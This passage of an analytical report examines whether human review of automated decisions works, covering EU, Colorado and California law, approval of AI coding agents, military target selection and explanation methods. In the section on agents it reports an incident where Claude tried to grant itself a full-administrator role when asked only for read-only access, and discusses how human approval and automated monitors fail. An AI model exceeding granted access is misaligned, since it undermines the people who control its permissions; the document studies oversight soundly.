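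Some official guidance nevertheless treats a decision as more likely to be solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Green criticises this, arguing that an agency that distrusts an algorithm enough to want frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. The guidance also gives organisations a reason to want overrides whether or not they are correct. The reviewers in the table who choose which cases to override at random would satisfy it just as well as the skilled ones.

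Recorded overrides can also give a false picture of what staff think and do. In Polish job centres, clerks could change the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Some worked around it without openly correcting the result, so a count of overrides would miss part of their influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, attributes the quality of oversight there to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, as well as to the clerks' psychology. A low override rate in such an office might reflect pressure from management more than trust in the algorithm.

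Finally, the calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the 60 corrected errors would have denied families their benefits and the 240 new ones were small overpayments, the review might be worth having despite the higher total number of errors. To judge that, an agency would have to check a sample of both the overridden and the accepted decisions against the right answer and consider how much harm each kind of mistake does.

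### Reasons for sign-off other than accuracy

Many supporters of human review would want it even if it caught no errors. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues that human dignity requires people to keep the final say over matters such as credit, employment and criminal justice. Unlike an algorithm, which applies the rules it already has, a person can respond to circumstances that the algorithm's designers did not foresee. Green criticises oversight policies but agrees that individual justice sometimes needs human judgment, and cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

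Another reason is that applicants need to be able to appeal to someone who can hear their side and change the result. Article 22C's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision serve this purpose. The person appealing can also supply facts that the system never had, much as callers to the hotline did. But Green points out that a right to request review puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and many of them won't know about the right or have the means to use it.

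Sign-off also identifies a person responsible for the decision, and that person may be blamed for an outcome they had little control over. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the companies and police leaders who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the officers, and that human oversight policies encourage this shifting of blame.

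These are good reasons to involve a person even if the person doesn't outperform the machine, but they apply only if the person thinks about the case. If a manager rejects a candidate after glancing at a red label, the candidate has not received individual consideration or a hearing, and the manager is responsible only in name.

### Why the duty of awareness is hard to enforce

The AI Act tries to counter automation bias by making overseers aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first time an EU law has explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias, and they doubt that authorities can easily enforce the provision. Providers may treat it as a duty to put a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing is not effective. The European experiment supports their concern.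 Participants knew that the generic model could lead them to discriminate, but followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

The Act also places the duty on the provider, which controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer handles, how long they have and what happens to them if they disagree with the system. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers training and support but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible as well, though the text does not settle this.

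A breach would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and it's impossible to tell from a single bad decision whether the overseer deferred to the machine or made the same mistake independently. Psychologists test for automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, which would be slow and expensive to repeat for a court case.

People sometimes disagree about whether an automated decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if the selection rate for each minority group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Suppose the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. But the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on such statistics than on context. A court can't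 find that the overseer wrongly accepted a bad output unless it can decide what the right output was.

For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on experts who review the conditions in which overseers worked, including the time stamps on their decisions and what they were told about automation bias. Time stamps could expose a recruiter who approved a ranking every few seconds, but they would be much less useful against one who spent two minutes on each ranking and still deferred to it.

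## Colorado and California: laws that ask for proof of human review

Two American states have tried to make companies show that a human review was real. Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, presumes that an AI score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score, and the company must produce evidence to show otherwise. California's law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires a person to find support for an automated case against a worker before the employer acts on it. Reviewers seem to catch more mistakes when they have information the system lacks, and both laws call for something close to that. However, a company could manufacture some of the evidence these laws accept.

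### How Colorado replaced its 2024 law

Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, SB 24-205, in 2024, but it never took effect. Senators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). A law firm's summary, Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, reports that the legislature dropped a duty of reasonable care, compulsory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Most of what remains is a duty to inform people and hear their complaints.

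The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with large exemptions for insurers and health-care providers that other laws already regulate. A company that uses an AI system for such a decision must give notice that it does so. If the company turns someone down, it must explain the system's role, and the person can correct wrong personal data and ask for a human to reconsider. The law doesn't require a human to take part in the original decision, so an employer may reject applicants automatically as long as it gives the notices and offers the review afterwards.

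These duties apply only if the system's output "materially influences" the decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

### The presumption and the evidence against it

Suppose a recruiter sees that the software gave a candidate 62 out of 100, reads the CV and turns the candidate down. Even the recruiter may not know whether the score made the difference. The statute lets the Attorney General adopt presumptions for such cases, and the rules adopted on 19 November 2026 contain one. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for the recruitment industry, quotes the adopted text. It works in three steps:

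1. The system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person.
2. Someone at the company looks at it before or during the decision. The rules now presume that it influenced the decision.
3. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, had the authority to conduct a separate review and knew the subject. It can also point to a decision that went against the output.

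In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. In a variant, the manager takes whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information, which leaves no grounds for a rebuttal. Many recruiters fall between these two cases. A recruiter who opens the ranking first and then skims the work samples of the top three has considered other information, but only about candidates the software had already picked.

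A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the law, so the law does not entitle the rejected candidate to an explanation or a second review. This is reasonable if the first review was careful, since a second would add less. But the rule also gives a company that dislikes sending explanations a reason to collect evidence of a careful review, whether or not one took place.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to an earlier version of the presumption, which had a third condition that the software's output be consistent with the final decision. This condition was in the August draft, as Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* explains, and remained in the October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the Chamber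 that the condition confused correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that this would penalise accuracy and weaken the incentive to have a human review at all.

The argument about correlation is sound. If the software and the reviewer each get 95% of yes-or-no decisions right, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²) even if the reviewer never uses the score. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that the score influenced the reviewer. The adopted wording that Staney quotes depends on whether the company looked at the output and does not mention agreement, so accuracy no longer triggers the presumption. Careful companies still have to prove their care. That seems fair, because only the company has the records, and a rejected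 candidate cannot find out how long a recruiter spent on the file.

Lenders had a more practical objection. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA, 2026) pointed out that in high-volume lending a fixed policy, such as a minimum credit score or a rule about bankruptcies, often settles the outcome without anyone analysing the case. Requiring evidence of a human's independent review doesn't suit such decisions. According to Crenshaw, the October draft accepted consistently applied cut-offs as grounds for rebuttal, which met at least part of this objection.

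### Review after a refusal

The second human review, which a rejected person can request, has a stricter definition. The statute calls it "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must also:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training for the review;
- not default to the system's output; and
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

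Crenshaw describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and objects that the October draft required more. That description omits the primary evidence and the ban on defaulting to the output, which do the most to distinguish a real review from a sign-off. Primary evidence could mean an applicant's payslips, for example, where the model had only an income figure that someone may have mistyped. The ban on defaulting is harder to apply because, like the AI Act's duty of awareness, it concerns what the reviewer was thinking.

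The company has 30 days after the decision to send its explanation and 15 days to answer a request for more information. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and finish the review within 45. Even a candidate who asks for review on the day the explanation arrives may wait 75 days from the rejection, and the employer may well have filled the job by then.

AI "may not assist" in this review. The ban stops a company from using a second model to check the first. If the two were trained on similar data, the second could repeat the first's mistakes. But the ban could also slow down a human reviewer, who might find an error in a long file sooner with a good search tool.

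The statute also limits the review requirement to what is "commercially reasonable". It doesn't define the phrase, leaving the Attorney General's rules to clarify it. A small landlord who refuses five applicants a year can easily reconsider each one. A lender that refuses fifty thousand could argue that it can't afford to, although a fault in its model would hurt far more people. If regulators accept that argument, the right to review will be weakest for people refused by the most heavily automated companies.

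### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, covers people who already have a job. The governor vetoed a predecessor in 2025, according to Crowell's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) records that the new bill became law on 30 September 2026. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Deactivating a delivery driver, for example, means cutting off their access to the app. If employers rely "primarily" on such a system, a human must corroborate the result and the worker must receive notice, according to the law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*.

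According to an analysis written for the California Legislature before the bill passed, the employer directs a reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and gather supporting information, which may include supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the worker's output, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the system's finding, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the finding against the worker. Colorado's reviewer, by contrast, has to consider evidence but may still uphold a weak decision.

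Legislators narrowed this duty. Another analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version, under which an employer had to investigate whenever it used the system's output to assist a decision. Now it has to investigate only if it relies primarily on the output, so an employer can argue that a manager's opinion carried more weight. California's separate privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, have a similar weakness. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they don't apply if a human is involved in the decision. To count as involved, the human must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

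Corroboration is doubtful when the reviewer has only the system's own data. Suppose a warehouse tracks workers through their handheld scanners. The software flags a worker for 50 idle minutes, and the reviewer finds a 50-minute gap in the scanner log. The software based its flag on that log, so a dead scanner battery could have produced both the gap and the flag while the worker was busy. Other items on the list can have the same defect. The personnel file may contain warnings that the same software issued, and the supervisor may have based the evaluation on its dashboard.

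A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose the system flags 1,000 workers, of whom 900 broke a rule and 100 did not. A reviewer who checks the log confirms all 1,000 flags, so 10% of the dismissals are wrong. Another reviewer interviews colleagues, who support the accusation in 90% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. This reviewer therefore confirms 810 true flags and 20 false ones, so about 2.4% of the dismissals are wrong, but the employer can't act against 90 workers who did break a rule.

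The analysis calls for an "independent investigation", and a court could reasonably hold that rereading the scanner log isn't one. But the list of supporting information is open-ended and makes no item compulsory, so employers could still try to rely on rereading the log. A better test would be whether the supporting evidence could have been different if the system had been wrong. A conversation with the worker, who would know about the dead battery, passes this test, but the scanner log doesn't.

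Colorado's rebuttal rule has a milder form of the problem. It calls for information "other than the ADMT output" (the output of the automated decision-making technology), and a CV counts even if the software scored the same CV. A recruiter who reads the CV can notice that the software misread a date, much as Pennsylvania's hotline staff responded to facts that their tool had misread. But the recruiter won't learn anything that the CV leaves out, so an interview or a work sample would add more.

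### Which evidence a company could stage

The kinds of evidence in the two laws differ in how closely they relate to good decisions and how easily a company could fake them.

| Evidence | Relation to better decisions | How to stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review of other information | Close, if the information is new to the system | Attach files that nobody read |
| Enough time | Necessary, but weak alone | Leave each case open on screen for a set number of minutes |
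| Authority to disagree | Necessary, but weak alone | Write it into the job description and discourage its use |
| Expertise | Helpful, especially for spotting odd cases | Collect certificates from a short course |
| Decisions against the output | Unclear without knowing who was right | Set a quota |
| Corroborating documents (California) | Close, if their source is independent | Print out the system's own records |

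Records of a reviewer's time and authority, like the time stamps in a case under the AI Act, can show more easily that a review was bad than that it was good.

A decision against the output is good evidence that the output did not determine the result in that particular case. It is much weaker evidence about the company's other decisions, and an employer could produce it by telling every recruiter to pass over one top-ranked candidate a week. Such a quota could make hiring worse while improving the company's record of human review, since random overrides can spoil more decisions than they fix. In its September comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce preferred indicators such as authority to review relevant information and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. This evidence is no harder to stage, because a company can grant that authority on paper without anyone using it.

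Notes that a reviewer makes during the review would be harder to fake, particularly if the software saves them before it reveals the score. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment in which Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, asked Colorado to require records of what the human decision-maker actually considered. An investigator could compare such notes with the file to see whether they mention anything specific to the candidate. Even honest notes don't show how many mistakes a reviewer misses. A company could learn that by testing reviewers with known errors.

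### Enforcement and the court order

In July, the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) and two consumer groups asked for rules that would close loopholes in Colorado's statute. At the October hearing, according to EPIC, its counsel Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility". The rebuttal is an obvious concern, because a company at first decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough to put a decision outside the law. If it wrongly decides that it is, the rejected candidate never receives the letter that would have prompted a complaint.

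Only the Attorney General can enforce the Colorado statute. The legislature gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, the Attorney General must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The department's annual reports will count lawsuits and correction periods, but not how often human review fixed a wrong decision. The statute provides that compliance is no defence under other laws, so an employer with perfect records can still lose a discrimination case.

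California may get more enforcement from workers. While the bill was pending, Mondaq reported that it carried a penalty of $500 per violation and allowed workers, the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors to sue. A dismissed worker also has a stronger reason to sue than a job applicant who may never learn why they were rejected.

For now, Colorado can't enforce its law. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and in April 2026 xAI, the US Justice Department and Colorado's Attorney General jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The order of 27 April from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, which includes SB 26-189. It gives xAI 28 days after final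 adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and bars enforcement over anything companies do up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. Staney reported on 3 December that the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. The duties will still begin on 1 January unless the court or the legislature intervenes, but companies will face no penalty under this law for ignoring them before the protection ends.

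## Human approval of AI agents and military targets

A recruiter who reconsiders a rejection under Colorado's law reads one file and makes one decision. Someone supervising an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending emails, may get a new request every few seconds. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to read each one, reading them all takes nearly 17 hours. A reviewer working eight hours without a break would have 14.4 seconds per action.

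Hiring more reviewers would fix the shortage of time but leave two other problems. Almost all requests are harmless, so a reviewer who approves them unread is nearly always right and gets no warning that the habit is dangerous. It's also hard to judge one action alone. Whether it is safe to delete a folder, for example, depends on whether anyone has copied the files, which may have happened forty steps earlier.

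### How often people approve

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and command. Users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

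Like an override rate, the 97% figure is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore ran a seeded test, in which known errors are secretly placed among real cases to count how many the reviewers catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

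Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937, or 89%. The testers had caught only six of the 116 it allowed. If people reviewed the commands that passed the automated check and caught the same six, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise from 89.0% to 89.6%.

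The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs and had little to lose, so a developer guarding a real database might catch more dangerous commands. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run without interruption. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The seeded test is better evidence, and even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

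Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026, reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

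That may be partly right, but The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also be attempting harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of the decline in supervision may therefore be a reasonable response to a better tool.

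Many users had stopped approving individual commands before Anthropic changed the default in August 2026. By June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks off.

### The argument from repetition

The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that human approval fails because people stop paying attention. Brandwine compares the reviewer to a new hospital worker who runs to every beeping machine, finds the patient fine each time, and gradually stops running. He says people who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

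The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test fits this account. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even near the start, before much repetition, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Some may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that a tool they had been given was safe.

Brandwine calls Amazon's alternative "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated checks limit what it can do, and the person who deployed it answers for the result. Hembree (2026) notes in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon has a commercial interest in this position, because it rents out the computing services on which customers run agents, and human review slows those agents down.

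Amazon still uses human review in its own business. It lost orders after an incident involving advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and it then added senior engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. This is compatible with Brandwine's argument, because a senior engineer who reviews a finished change makes one considered decision about a large piece of work, which is more like judging a plan than approving two hundred commands.

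### Which laws apply to agents

Most approval requests from AI agents are a product feature that no law requires. From December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties will cover agents used for high-risk purposes, such as ranking job applicants. Even then, Article 14 generally doesn't require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where for most uses at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody tells companies how to provide the oversight or who should provide it.

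Article 22 of the GDPR and the Colorado and California laws apply to decisions based on how they affect a person. They could apply to an agent that refuses a loan or cuts a driver off from an app. They don't apply when an agent deletes a company's production database, however much damage that does, because the agent hasn't made a decision about anyone. The GDPR also requires companies to keep personal data secure, and customers may be able to sue for their losses, but neither of these means that a person must approve an agent's commands.

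A legislature could close this gap by requiring human approval for every action. Anthropic argues against such a mandate because it would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company is an interested party, but its test supports the argument. If reviewers in ordinary use did no better than the testers, a business could fully comply by requiring a named person's approval for every command and still stop only about one dangerous command in seven.

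### Weapons that select targets and software that suggests them

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The main US rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this phrase from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

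There is a case for leaving the phrase open, because one standard would not suit both a ship's crew with seconds to shoot down an incoming missile and officers who may have days to plan the bombing of a house. But the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target. Under certain conditions, it allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

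The US Department of Defense also has a requirement that concerns safety more directly. A weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, and testers can measure both. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only that department and not the CIA.

Software that only recommends targets does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon if a person orders the strike. The South China Morning Post reported that the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse data and recommend operations in the war with Iran. Adding a person who approves the output can change the legal category without changing the result, as with the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions.

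After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's term for advanced AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as adding that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This second statement is narrower because it covers only major actions. Human involvement also doesn't require human approval of each target, since an officer who launches a campaign is involved in it even if software then picks a thousand targets.

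According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Voice of America reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the written outcomes of the leaders' September summit, which include an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents but nothing about humans in military decisions.

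A narrower and clearer understanding came earlier, in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons (CNAS, *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI*, 2026). A nuclear launch is a rare and momentous decision, whereas conventional targeting can involve a person approving many strikes in a single day.

### The reports from Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The article described a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had been involved in using AI to generate targets. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was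 a man, although the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

Outsiders can't settle this dispute because the records are secret and the officers are anonymous. The officers' first-hand accounts broadly agree, which makes them hard to dismiss, but six people can't establish how a whole army worked. The military's reply is mostly about what its rules require, while the officers described what they say people did. Both could be accurate, just as Ontario's hospitals could require a checklist that surgical teams didn't complete.

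If the officers are right, the check could hardly have worked, because confirming that a target is a man catches an error only when the system has marked a woman. It would miss a man with the same name as a militant, or one using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, and the article reported that the system made both kinds of mistake. One officer told The Guardian, which published the same testimony, of checking dozens of targets a day. At 20 seconds each, even a hundred would take just over half an hour, so the number of targets doesn't explain the haste.

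The laws of war already require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. A 20-second check would be difficult to defend under that standard when more time was available, so if this happened, it was largely a failure of enforcement. The check would still have satisfied a rule requiring only that a human approve each strike.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest human often takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

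One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it had closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it returned control to them when taking over was hardest.

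A developer who approves the one destructive command among 2,000 is in a similar position. The log records a human approval that the employer can point to. According to Hembree, IBM has warned that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". Amazon's system could also produce scapegoats, since it holds an engineer responsible for whatever an agent does. This is fairer if the engineer chose the agent's task and permissions and had enough time to do it properly, and much less fair if a manager set them.

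### Alternatives to approving everything

People could approve only the actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions, such as emailing a customer, are irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 2,000 actions a day would take 16 irreversible ones, which a reviewer could check in 80 minutes at five minutes each. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works roughly this way, automating approvals for coding but personally reviewing actions that affect other teams.

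A person or a system still has to pick out the 16 actions, and any that are missed will go ahead unreviewed. The 0.8% figure is an AI model's estimate, from traffic in which nearly half of the actions are software engineering. The share would probably be higher for an agent that makes payments. This approach would not reduce the number of reviews for air strikes, because every strike is irreversible.

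Limits set in advance work without anyone having to pay attention at the moment of action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing records, and it tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated check stopped it, but an agent without permission to grant that role could not have assigned it even without the check. Such limits work only if someone foresees the danger. A commander can restrict a weapon to a certain area and hour, but a family may enter the area after the commander has decided. Limits that are too tight also tempt people to switch them off, as many Claude Code users did with permission checks.

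Supervisors can also check a random sample afterwards. Reading 5% of 2,000 actions, at 30 seconds each, takes 50 minutes. If 1% of the actions contain a mistake, supervisors will find about one a day, enough to estimate the error rate within a few weeks. But if only two of the 2,000 are disastrous, the sample has a 90% chance of missing both, and finding one afterwards may be too late. Supervisors can therefore use sampling to judge whether an agent is reliable enough to keep using, but they can't rely on it to prevent a particular disaster.

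According to Abraham's sources, before the Israeli military approved wide use of the system, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found that about 90% of the identifications were correct. Commanders could therefore expect roughly one name in ten to be wrong, but they didn't know which ones, and a 20-second check was unlikely to find them.

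## The right to an explanation

Reviewers catch more mistakes when they have information the system lacks. The person affected by a decision often has such information. Rejected borrowers, for example, know what they earn and how long they have held their jobs. But they can't use that knowledge until they learn what the lender's system had on file and how it counted against them. European and American lawmakers have therefore given people a right to the reasons for decisions about them.

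People expect an explanation to serve three purposes. A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know which facts and criteria led to the refusal, precisely enough to dispute them. A bank employee reviewing the refusal wants help judging whether it was correct. An engineer wants to know how the system behaves across thousands of cases, including those nobody has complained about. If a borrower earns €2,100 a month and the bank's letter states that it recorded €1,200, the borrower may need no further explanation, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from the letter about how the system behaves in other cases.

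### What the laws require

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had refused the contract to a customer, CK, because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that any further detail was a trade secret.

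The court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must tell her which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

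Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require a decision to be solely automated, so it covers some decisions that Article 15(1)(h) may not. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit, and the decision significantly affects someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But the right depends on a system being classed as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the main duties for that category to December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect before then.

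Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. However, the official commentary on the rule lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it hurt the applicant, so "length of employment" is an acceptable reason.

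A vague explanation can leave an applicant with little to dispute. Kerry Thornhill's comment on Colorado's rules, published by Contestability, compares telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" with telling them that it recorded four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve. An applicant given the second reason can check the record, question how the employer applied the criterion, or argue that four months was enough.

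### How software produces a reason

A complex model doesn't produce reasons along with its scores, so companies often generate them afterwards with separate software. One widely used method, LIME, works as follows:

1. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, with a slightly higher income in one, a shorter job history in another, and so on.
2. It has the model score every copy.
3. It fits a simple formula to those scores, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the real applicant.
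4. It reports the factors that matter most in the simple formula.

In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, LIME looks for the simple formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*x*′) [*f*(*x*′) − *g*(*x*′)]² + Ω(*g*),

where *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for an altered copy *x*′, π(*x*′) is larger for copies closer to the applicant, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. The result describes the model's behaviour near one applicant and may be wrong about anyone else.

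SHAP, another common method, compares the applicant with a reference group. It swaps the applicant's facts for the group's, records how much the score changes with each swap, and averages over the possible orders of swapping. Each factor gets a number, and the numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average score. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change that would have reversed the decision, such as a higher income.

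Suppose a bank gives applicants 10 points for every €1,000 of monthly income and 5 points for every year in their current job, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. Lena earns €2,000 a month and, according to the bank's file, has been in her job for two years. She scores 30 points, so the bank refuses her the loan.

| | Lena | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
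| Monthly income | €2,000 (20 points) | €3,000 (30 points) | €2,500 (25 points) |
| Years in job | 2 (10 points) | 3 (15 points) | 5 (25 points) |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 50 |

Compared with all applicants, Lena lost 10 points on income and 5 on time in her job, so SHAP gives income as the main reason. Compared with people who just passed, she lost 5 points on income and 15 on time in her job, so the main reason is her short job history. Both explanations describe the same formula correctly, and the commentary on Regulation B allows lenders to choose reasons using either comparison.

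The bank has a similar choice among counterfactuals. It could truthfully tell Lena that it would have lent to her if she earned €4,000, if she had been in her job for six years, or if she earned €3,000 and had been in her job for four years.

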